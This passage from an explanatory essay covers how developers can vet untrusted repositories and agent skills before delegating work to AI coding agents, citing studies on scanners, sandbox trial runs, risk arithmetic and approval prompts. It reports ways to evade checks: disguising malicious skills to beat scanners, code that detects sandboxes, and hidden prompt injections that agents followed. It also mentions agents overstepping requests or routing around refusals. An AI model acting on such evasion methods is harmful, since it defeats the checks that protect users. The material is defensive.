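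A checker can detect this substitution by recompiling the inspected source and comparing the result with the supplied file. This check caught all 100 substitutions and raised no false alarms on the 86 legitimate packages that included source code. The developer could get similar protection by deleting the compiled Python files before running the project, so that Python rebuilds them, but this would break the occasional legitimate project that supplies a compiled file without its source.

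Some content appears only at run time. Imankulov's backdoor ran whatever a server sent back, so someone reading the source could see the request but not the code that would run. A program can also write new instructions for the agent while the program is running. Even when every file is present from the start, Python may use either the source or the compiled copy, depending partly on its version and settings.

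Dependencies fetched from elsewhere create a third gap, because the repository itself may contain no malicious code. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) asked agents to set up ordinary-looking projects with altered instructions. Some instructions named the wrong package, while others pointed to an untrusted download source or a version with known security flaws. Across nine combinations of harness and model, the agents caught most of the wrong names, usually missed the untrusted sources, and installed the flawed versions every time.

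The results depended on the combination of model and harness. Claude Opus 4.8 caught one untrusted source in all 10 runs in Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught a different untrusted source in all 10 runs in Copilot CLI, but in none in Claude Code. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that does well in one harness will do well in another.

Agents sometimes installed a package and then warned about it, which is too late if the package runs code during installation. Bagmar and Saraf wrote an ordinary program that checks names, sources and versions before installation. It caught 10 of 11 attacks, though they had built it for those attacks. It missed a misleading error message that every agent had caught, so the program and the agent work better together.

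### What scanners catch before anything runs

Scanners can do very well on malicious skills that weren't designed to evade them. Yang and colleagues, who described Tencent's scanner, also released SkillTrustBench, a benchmark of 5,520 skills. With the strongest models, the scanner found nearly all the harmful ones. Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scan Before You Install* that their scanner caught 95.9% of the harmful skills in a 556-skill subset and wrongly flagged 4.2% of the safe ones.

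Other scanners flag so many benign skills that their warnings mean little. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, tested several on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. Cisco's scanner flagged 33 of the benign skills in its default setup and 40 with a small language model added. A general malware-matching tool flagged 49. A fourth setup flagged only 17 but missed 54 of the malicious skills. *Context Matters* (2026) sensibly treats scanner results as alerts to investigate, since scanners rest on different assumptions about what is risky.

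Scanners do much worse when an author tests material against them in advance. Ji and colleagues took 1,613 malicious skills from a public marketplace and disguised them without removing the harmful behaviour. They assumed that the attacker could read the scanners' rules, which is realistic because the scanners were open source. Against the stronger of two disguise methods, each of the eight scanners tested missed more than 90% of the skills it had flagged before the disguise. Two expensive scanners checked only a sample of 100 skills.

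The disguises didn't make skills noticeably less useful. When the researchers applied them to the skills in a separate benchmark of ordinary tasks, Codex and Claude Code completed about as many tasks as before. A user might therefore install a disguised skill, find that it works, and have no reason to suspect it.

Gandhi and colleagues didn't test their scanner against this kind of author, and left its resistance to evasion and manipulation for future work. The scanner checks for some common prompt injections and tells its model to treat the skill as data. It doesn't execute skills, so it can't examine code fetched from the network or, in many cases, code assembled at run time. The 95.9% detection rate is therefore weak evidence of how well it would perform against an author who had studied it.

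A capable model can still catch a lot of harmful material by reading it. In *SkillMutator*, Kim, Song and Shin (2026) created skills whose harm depended on the instructions and code together. Existing scanners caught at most 17%, partly because the researchers had revised the skills using scanner feedback. On the 76 hardest cases, GPT-5.4 caught 86.8%, and a small model trained for the job caught 88.2%. The researchers prefer checking before execution because running an untrusted skill can cause the harm the check was meant to prevent. That risk is a good reason not to test skills on an everyday computer, but a disposable machine removes most of it.

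### A trial run of the take-home test

*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear procedure for testing suspicious skills. It might be adapted to the interview repository as follows.

1. Create a new virtual machine or rent a server, and copy the repository onto it. Don't share folders with the everyday computer or log in to any accounts.
2. Plant decoy credentials where real ones would normally be, such as a fake SSH key and a fake cloud password. They should open nothing, and each should contain a value used only in this run.
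3. Start recording file changes, new programs and network connections before running anything from the project.
4. Perform the task the recruiter expects, which means installing the dependencies, starting the program and running its tests.
5. Check whether anything read the decoys and whether their contents left the machine.
6. Save the records somewhere else, then destroy the machine.

The developer can run the take-home project's commands directly, but testing a skill requires an agent to follow its written instructions. Zhao and colleagues phrase the task as an ordinary request. If they suspect that a skill steals SSH keys, for example, they might ask the agent to work on a private code repository, where looking for a key would be normal. They use fixed rules to check whether the recorded events support each suspicion, then review the evidence and decide for themselves whether the skill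 is malicious, rather than leaving that decision to the agent.

An agent inside the machine also needs to reach its model, and the access key for this may be the only real secret there. The developer could use a temporary key with a low spending limit and revoke it afterwards.

The developer also has to decide how much network access to allow. Ji and colleagues let their sandbox connect directly to the internet, which makes an attack more likely to unfold but could also let it reach other people's machines. Truong-Le and colleagues instructed their agent to skip dangerous actions and record what it skipped. For the take-home test, a sensible first run would allow connections only to the site that supplies the project's packages. If the test suite then tries to contact an unknown server, the developer has a good reason to stop without seeing what the server would have sent.

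### What each observation can show

| Observation | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's actions and refusals | Text in the material may have led the agent to try something | A refusal doesn't show that the harmful action happened |
| Programs started | Installing or testing the project launched another program | Honest projects start other programs too |
| Files read | A program opened the decoy SSH key | It may have had a legitimate reason |
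| Files changed | The project altered something outside its own folder, such as a start-up file | The change may be part of a normal installation |
| Network connections | The project contacted an unexpected address | Encryption may hide what it sent |
| Decoy data leaving the machine | The project sent out something it had no reason to send | Other data may have left unnoticed |

Some commercial sandboxes can fill in part of the right-hand column. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes one, SandyClaw, that decrypts a skill's network traffic inside the sandbox to look for stolen data.

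A program might also encode a decoy password before sending it, so searching the traffic for the original password could miss the theft. Ji and colleagues' detector, SkillDetonate, handles this by tracking marked data. When a program tries to read a sensitive file, the detector supplies a marker instead of the real contents. It then treats anything that program writes as marked too. The detector reports a leak if marked data, in any form, goes to an address that isn't on an approved list.

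The agent's model also receives only the marker. If the marker later appears in a command the model writes, the detector can identify the command as using data from the protected file.

These records help with the evidence circle because they don't depend on what the author says about the project. A comment might convince a model that a connection is harmless, but it can't remove the connection from the log. The protection is weaker if a model interprets the log, since file names and program output can contain text the author wrote.

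Interpretation can go wrong even without an attack. In Truong-Le and colleagues' study, the system flagged a benign research skill because of its ordinary installation command and its use of an access key. The trial-run score was below the malware threshold, but the model still gave the skill a final risk score of 92 out of 100. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) uses a stricter rule, counting a suspicious skill as malicious only if the log contains a specific harmful action traceable to that skill.

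### How much running the material helps

Truong-Le and colleagues gave the same system different kinds of evidence about the 140 skills in their test.

| Evidence supplied | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Benign skills flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's files | 54 | 21 |
| Files and scanner findings | 28 | 3 |
| Files and trial-run records | 63 | 5 |
| All three | 68 | 5 |

Trial-run records improved the results in both columns. Scanner findings alone made the system much too reluctant to call anything malicious, but adding them to the trial-run records helped it catch five more skills.

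Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on a benchmark of 150 malicious skills, each in its original form and two disguised forms. SkillDetonate caught 97% on average and wrongly flagged 2% of benign skills. They then tested it on 622 malicious skills found in the real world, again with and without disguises.

| Method | Original skills caught | First disguise | Second disguise | Average time per skill |
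|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner | 98.6% | 10.1% | 9.6% | 21 s |
| An agent asked whether the skill is malicious | 84.1% | 79.4% | 56.6% | 38 s |
| SkillDetonate | 87.6% | 83.8% | 90.5% | 153 s |

Cisco's scanner was the best of the three on the original skills, so a trial run isn't a reason to skip a scan. But when the skills were disguised, its detection rate fell from about 99% to 10%, while SkillDetonate's stayed fairly steady and averaged 87%. The plain agent, which did roughly what the developer's read-only agent does, held up much better than the scanner but missed more than 40% of the skills under the second disguise.

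The 87% is somewhat inflated, because the researchers started with 703 real-world skills and left out 81 whose harmful behaviour they couldn't reproduce in their Linux sandbox. If all 81 counted as misses, the average would fall to about 77%. But SkillDetonate also caught 89% of the benchmark skills when the researchers disguised them with another team's method, which suggests that it wasn't tuned only to their own methods.

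When the researchers turned off SkillDetonate's tracking of marked data, detection on the benchmark barely changed, but false alarms rose from 2% to 16%, because legitimate skills also read sensitive files and use the network. When they stopped it from following instructions that a skill created during the run, detection under one disguise fell from 95% to 30%.

### Behaviour that a trial run misses

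A trial run that shows no harm is weaker evidence of safety than a logged theft is of harm, so Zhao and colleagues use three outcomes. A suspicion is "confirmed" if the records show the harm, and "refuted" only if the suspicious operation ran under full monitoring and the harm didn't follow. Everything else is "inconclusive", including runs that time out or never reach the suspicious code.

Some programs wait before doing anything harmful. Truong-Le and colleagues stopped each run after five minutes, and Ji and colleagues after 15, so both would have missed malware that did nothing until the next day. Other code may run only when someone reopens the project, as the malicious Claude Code hooks reported by Datadog Security Labs did. The developer could restart the machine and reopen the project, or repeat the run with the clock set to a later date, but can't try every possible trigger.

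Other programs check for signs of a sandbox, such as an empty home folder, and run harmlessly if they find them. Skills can also include prompts that ask the agent whether it seems to be in a test. More realistic machines make sandboxes harder to detect, but Ji and colleagues acknowledge that no sandbox is guaranteed to trigger every hidden behaviour.

An attack may also depend on a particular user, account or location. A recruiter's server could send harmless code to a rented server and malware to a home IP address. SkillDetonate missed some malicious skills because they needed a working server or access key that the sandbox didn't provide.

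Its real-world misses happened most often because the agent read a malicious instruction but didn't follow it. A cautious model is safer for everyday work but can make a trial run less informative. Ji and colleagues suggest building an agent that follows every instruction inside the sandbox. Truong-Le and colleagues instead record a refused instruction as evidence of intent, provided they can trace it to the skill's own files. Recording refusals seems better for the developer, who needs to know that the instruction exists and gains little from watching it succeed.

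The time a trial run takes matters more to a marketplace than to one developer. Zhao and colleagues collected 66,157 skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace. At SkillDetonate's average of 153 seconds per skill, running them one at a time would take about 117 days. The team used a scanner to select 2,473 candidates, gave only those a trial run, and confirmed 627 as malicious after reviewing the evidence by hand. Scanning first saved a great deal of work, but a disguised skill that passed the scanner would never have reached the sandbox. The developer has only one repository to check, so they can do a trial run even if the scan finds nothing.

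### Copying results back

Destroying the machine protects the developer only if they haven't already copied harmful files from it to their own computer. The project folder may now contain downloaded programs, changed settings or instruction files that weren't there during the read-only review. If the developer fixed the recruiter's bug during the trial, they should copy out only their own changes, as plain text, and read them before using them elsewhere.

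Logs and saved conversations also need care because they may contain the author's words. Gandhi and colleagues tested a related problem in which an agent could send Slack messages and retrieve a saved earlier session containing a hidden instruction from a GitHub issue. GPT-5.2-Codex followed the instruction in 2 of 12 runs, and GLM-5 in 7 of 12. The developer should therefore keep the raw log away from their everyday agent and pass on only a few fixed facts from it, such as whether a decoy left the machine.

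## Deciding when to delegate and how much

Even if a read-only review and a trial run both find nothing wrong, the developer may still not know whether to let an agent work on the project with their real files and accounts. Clean results lower the risk but don't remove it. The developer has to estimate the remaining risk and how much they could lose, then weigh both against what they would gain from giving the agent more access.

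### How much a clean result lowers the risk

A check's detection rate, *d*, is the share of malicious projects it flags. Its false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of honest projects it wrongly flags. When the check finds nothing, the odds of malice change as follows:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*)

The odds are the chance that the project is malicious divided by the chance that it is honest. The numerator of the fraction is the share of malicious projects that pass the check, and the denominator is the share of honest projects that pass.

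Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 projects are malicious, a starting risk of 1%. A check with a detection rate of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 2% clears 3 malicious projects and 9,702 honest ones. A cleared project has a 3 in 9,705 chance of being malicious, or about 0.03%. If attackers have learned to evade the check and cut its detection rate to 10%, it clears 90 malicious projects. The risk after a clean result is then about 0.92%, almost the same as the starting 1%.

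These numbers are illustrative, but the detection rates come from tests. Ji and colleagues measured roughly the first pair for their sandboxed detector, while the 10% is the best ordinary scanner's detection rate on disguised skills.

Whether 0.03% is low enough depends on the stakes. If full access would save the developer $20 worth of time and a malicious project would cost them $50,000, full access is worthwhile on average only when the risk is below 20/50,000, or 0.04%. The expected loss is about $15 in the first case, which is less than the $20 saved, and about $460 in the second, which is far more.

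The starting risk matters as much as the check, and it varies widely with the source. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. Zhao and colleagues confirmed that just under 1% of the skills they collected from ClawHub were malicious. But *SkillGate* (2026) cites a report that one campaign in February 2026 accounted for roughly 20% of the skills listed there. For a take-home test from an unknown recruiter, the developer might reasonably start by assuming a 50% chance that it is malicious.

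| Starting risk | After a clean result, 97% detection | After a clean result, 10% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 0.005% | 0.15% |
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.92% |
| 20% | 0.76% | 19% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 48% |

Only the first two results in the middle column fall below the 0.04% threshold. Even a very good check can't justify full access to the take-home test at these stakes.

The 1% case passes only narrowly. If 2% of malicious authors had learned to evade the check, its average detection rate would fall to about 95% and the risk after a clean result would rise to 0.05%, which is above the threshold. The developer usually can't know what share of malicious authors have learned to evade it.

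The false-alarm rate matters more when the check gives a warning. At a starting risk of 1%, the check in the example would flag 97 malicious projects and 198 benign ones, so about two-thirds of its warnings would be wrong. In a real search of about 150,000 skills, *MalSkills* (2026) flagged 620, of which 400 proved malicious when the researchers reviewed them by hand. A warning is therefore a reason to read the flagged lines before drawing a conclusion. A very low false-alarm rate can also be a bad sign, because a check that rarely flags anything will clear most malware. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), VirusTotal wrongly flagged only 4 of 4,000 benign skills but caught 21.6% of the malicious ones.

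### A test that says "safe" either way

If a check clears malicious and honest projects equally often, the fraction equals 1 and a clean result provides no evidence. Treating it as evidence is similar to a mistake philosophers call bootstrapping. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, who believes her car's fuel gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and the gauge was right. After many such readings, she decides that the gauge is reliable, but she would have reached the same conclusion with a broken one. Stewart Cohen argued that this problem affects any theory that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know it is reliable. A developer whose agent clears 50 repositories makes the same mistake by counting them as 50 correct verdicts.

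In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum calls this a "no-lose investigation" because it could support the conclusion but never count against it. In his example, a king wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if he has any, and convincing false ones if he doesn't. The king will hear much the same stories either way, so they shouldn't persuade him.

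Some philosophers accept a little circularity because the alternative seems to be doubting everything. Nobody can check their eyesight without eventually relying on their senses, and Crispin Wright argues that people are entitled to trust such basic sources without evidence. That is reasonable for eyesight, but an agent is more like Roxanne's fuel gauge, which she could check with a dipstick, because the developer can give the agent projects already known to be malicious and count how many it misses. Peter Markie's *Easy knowledge* distinguishes whether an inference passes on support from whether it begs the question. So even if the agent's past verdicts were well supported, they couldn't settle the doubts of a developer who questions the agent itself.

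### Evidence from outside the material

A second check can lower the odds again by its own ratio if it doesn't fail on the same projects as the first. The most useful extra evidence therefore comes from a source the author doesn't control.

The developer can start by finding the company's website or phone number independently and asking whether it sent the test. This would expose someone impersonating a real company's recruiter, though not someone who had set up a convincing fake company.

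The author's history helps if it would be hard to fake. A new account with a clean record is weak evidence, because attackers republish the same malicious skill under new author names, as *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports. Several years of public work that other people use is much better evidence, although an attacker may have taken over the account. A marketplace's security checks are also limited evidence. *MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that had such protections.

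A digital signature can show that the holder of a particular key approved these exact files. This helps if the developer already has reason to trust the key holder, since it rules out tampering by anyone without the key. It is not evidence of a stranger's good intentions, because criminals can sign malware with their own keys.

Another option is a reviewer that never sees the author's text. Claude Code's auto mode uses a separate classifier model to decide whether to allow the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier sees the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the files the agent has read or the agent's explanations. If a README leads the agent to try to send passwords to a website, the classifier sees only an attempt to send passwords to a site the user never mentioned. Giving the classifier the missing text made it worse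 at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

This classifier can't determine whether a repository is safe, and it missed 17% of the 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped. But if it blocks an attempt to send passwords just after the agent reads the README, the developer has good reason to suspect the README.

A trial run provides different evidence from reading the files, but both checks can miss the same harmful code. If the recruiter's server won't send that code until next week, neither the files nor today's log will contain it.

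### Why two models may fail together

Suppose two models each miss 10% of malicious projects. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of malicious projects will get past both. If the same misleading text fools both models, 10% will still get past them, and their agreement will make the developer more confident without good reason.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes they were worth is approximately

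*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

where *k* is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, this gives about 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. At the same correlation, two models would be worth about 1.4 votes.

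Kohli's models judged sentences, which is very different from reviewing code, and nobody was trying to mislead them. An attacker could increase the overlap. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), prompt injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average. The large public competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* produced strategies that worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on several model families.

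Using models from different developers protects against some attacks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested text strings that a program had optimised against a small Qwen model. They worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such strings probably exploit quirks of one model family, but a plausible lie can mislead any model that understands it.

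Other evidence suggests that using different models isn't enough to guard against ordinary mistakes either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that choosing judges from different model families didn't consistently make their errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among more accurate models, so upgrading both reviewers might reduce their mistakes but make the remaining ones more alike. It seems better to give the second model different evidence, such as the code without its comments and documentation, or a few facts from the trial run.

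### A ladder of grants

The developer can grant the agent access in steps, each giving it a little more than the last. Each step has its own condition that must be met before it begins, and a reason to return to an earlier step.

| Grant | Entry condition | Worst remaining loss | What sends the material back down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the files | The agent can't run commands, edit files, browse the web or reach secrets | A false verdict, and disclosure of the files to the model's provider | A confirmed malicious finding, after which the developer deletes the project |
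| Run it in a disposable machine | The reading found no reason to stop, and the machine holds no real accounts | The machine, its temporary model key, and misuse of its network connection | A program sends out decoy data or contacts an address nobody can explain |
| Edit a copy | The trial run finished without unexplained behaviour | Harmful code in the changes the developer copies out | Changes outside the task, or a new version from the author |
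| Use limited credentials | The task needs a particular service, and evidence from outside the project supports the author | Everything the credential can read, change or delete | Use of the credential for anything else |
| Full delegation | The risk is below the threshold for everything the user can access | The user's files and accounts, and any systems they reach | A change to approved files that can run code, or doubts about who controls the project |

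The threshold rises as the possible loss falls. With the same $20 benefit, a worst loss of $2,000 would allow a risk of up to 1%, and a worst loss of $200 would allow up to 10%. The take-home test still has a 3% risk after a clean result from the 97% check, so the developer can let the agent edit a copy if that could cost them at most $200, but they shouldn't give it a credential that could cost them $2,000.

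The benefit in this calculation is what the developer gains over the previous rung. The job might be worth thousands of dollars, but they can fix the bug in a disposable machine and send the recruiter the changes. Full delegation would only save them some time, so the developer never needs to go past the third rung for the take-home test.

The copy should stay inside the disposable machine. A Git worktree is a poor substitute because, as VS Code warns, it separates the files without limiting access to the machine or outside services. Worktree sessions in VS Code also run every tool call without confirmation, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*.

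If a real project needs credentials, they should be short-lived and grant as little access as possible. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, the user's GitHub login never enters the virtual machine. The machine holds a temporary credential, and an outside program adds the real one to permitted requests. This program blocks branch deletion, but the agent can still update any branch that the connected account can.

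The material's author shouldn't be able to increase the access it gets. A statement in the README that the tests need a cloud password is the recruiter's unverified claim. The developer can try a fake password or an empty test account first. If the project works only with the real password, the developer has another reason to be suspicious.

Delegating less to an agent takes more than closing it. Choosing "Always Allow" in VS Code saves an approval for future sessions, even after a restart. According to VS Code's documentation, clearing saved approvals doesn't revoke credentials, and stopping a request doesn't undo completed commands. If the agent misuses a credential, the developer should stop the agent, revoke the credential through the service that issued it, and then check what has already changed. They should check the harness's records and the service's logs, because the agent's own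 account may repeat claims from the untrusted material.

### What people do with approval prompts

The ladder has four decisions after the first reading. An agent that asks about every action can require hundreds, and people stop looking closely.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from an earlier 93%. A controlled study gives better evidence of how closely users check these prompts. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

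The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so the 13.6% may be too pessimistic. The lack of stakes is less likely to explain the decline during a session, which habituation would predict. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the gap is large, and only 6 testers caught a command that the check allowed.

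Reviewing code carefully doesn't seem to stop developers from approving agents' actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or bad practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70% compared with 43%). That gap remained after the analysis accounted for how much and how long people had used agents. The answers are self-reported and the sample doesn't represent all developers, but the results give little support to the idea that warning people about the risk will fix the problem.

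Even an attentive user may not have enough information to judge an agent's request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the user's review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt hadn't shown what would happen. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but a user who approves it is approving whatever is inside that script. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents often look for another way to reach the same goal, so refusing a request may not stop them.

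Many users respond to frequent permission prompts by turning them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically allows some shell commands, and many of these rules let the agent run any Python or Node.js program. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks. A system that prompts too often can therefore leave users less protected than one that prompts rarely.

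### Fewer prompts in better places

Users do engage with some questions. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections were probably about quality, not safety. Still, a plan gives users something they can judge, which a single command often doesn't. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected code changes line by line were also less likely to approve several types of risky action without scrutiny.

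This supports asking for approval when the material moves up a rung. The harness could show what the agent would gain access to, the worst it could do with that access, and whether the user could undo it. Within a rung, the sandbox would enforce the limits without further requests for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that automatic approval inside a sandbox is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly, so the developer should test the sandbox's limits before relying on them.

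An automatic reviewer could replace many of the remaining prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of 21 proposals and 5 commercial agents that found users often have to choose between repeated approval and automated decisions they can't inspect. The testers' results suggest that automation is usually the better choice for routine work, but it has a weakness when the project comes from a stranger. By default, the classifier that Anthropic describes treats the repository the agent is working in as trusted and lets the agent install the packages listed there. In Imankulov's case, installing them would have started the backdoor. Another default rule blocks code cloned from outside repositories, so the result might depend on which rule the classifier applied.

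Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. This fallback makes sense in a trusted project, where the classifier may be too strict. With the take-home test, it would leave a tired developer to judge an agent that had just tried several dangerous things. In a stranger's project, repeated blocks should instead lead to a lower level of delegation.

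### Isolating everything without vetting it

If vetting is unreliable and prompts wear people out, the developer could skip both and run every unfamiliar project in a disposable machine. That protection wouldn't depend on an agent recognising malware.

Isolation is often cheaper than vetting. Suppose isolation costs $5 worth of time per project and cuts the worst loss from $50,000 to $200. At a 1% starting risk, its average cost is $7, including an expected loss of $2. Vetting with the 97% check and then giving full access would cost about $15 in expected losses even if the check were free, and about $460 if attackers had learned to evade it. Vetting can be cheaper only when the starting risk is very low. At 0.16%, it leaves an expected loss of about $2.45, so vetting with an inexpensive check could cost less than isolation.

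Isolation can also fail. If 1 in 100 disposable machines accidentally had access to the developer's real accounts, the expected loss at a 1% starting risk would rise by about $5. Isolation would still be cheaper than vetting in this example, but only slightly. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network or the user's own machine weakens the isolation. People who find sandboxing too inconvenient may stop using it, so the $5 estimate is probably too low for complicated projects.

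Isolation works best when little has to leave the machine. The take-home test is a good fit because the developer needs to send back only a small change. A company that wants to put the same code in its product has to vet it, because the code will eventually run outside the sandbox with access to customers' data. Isolation also doesn't help a journal editor who asks an agent whether a paper's results are sound, because hidden text can still mislead the agent.
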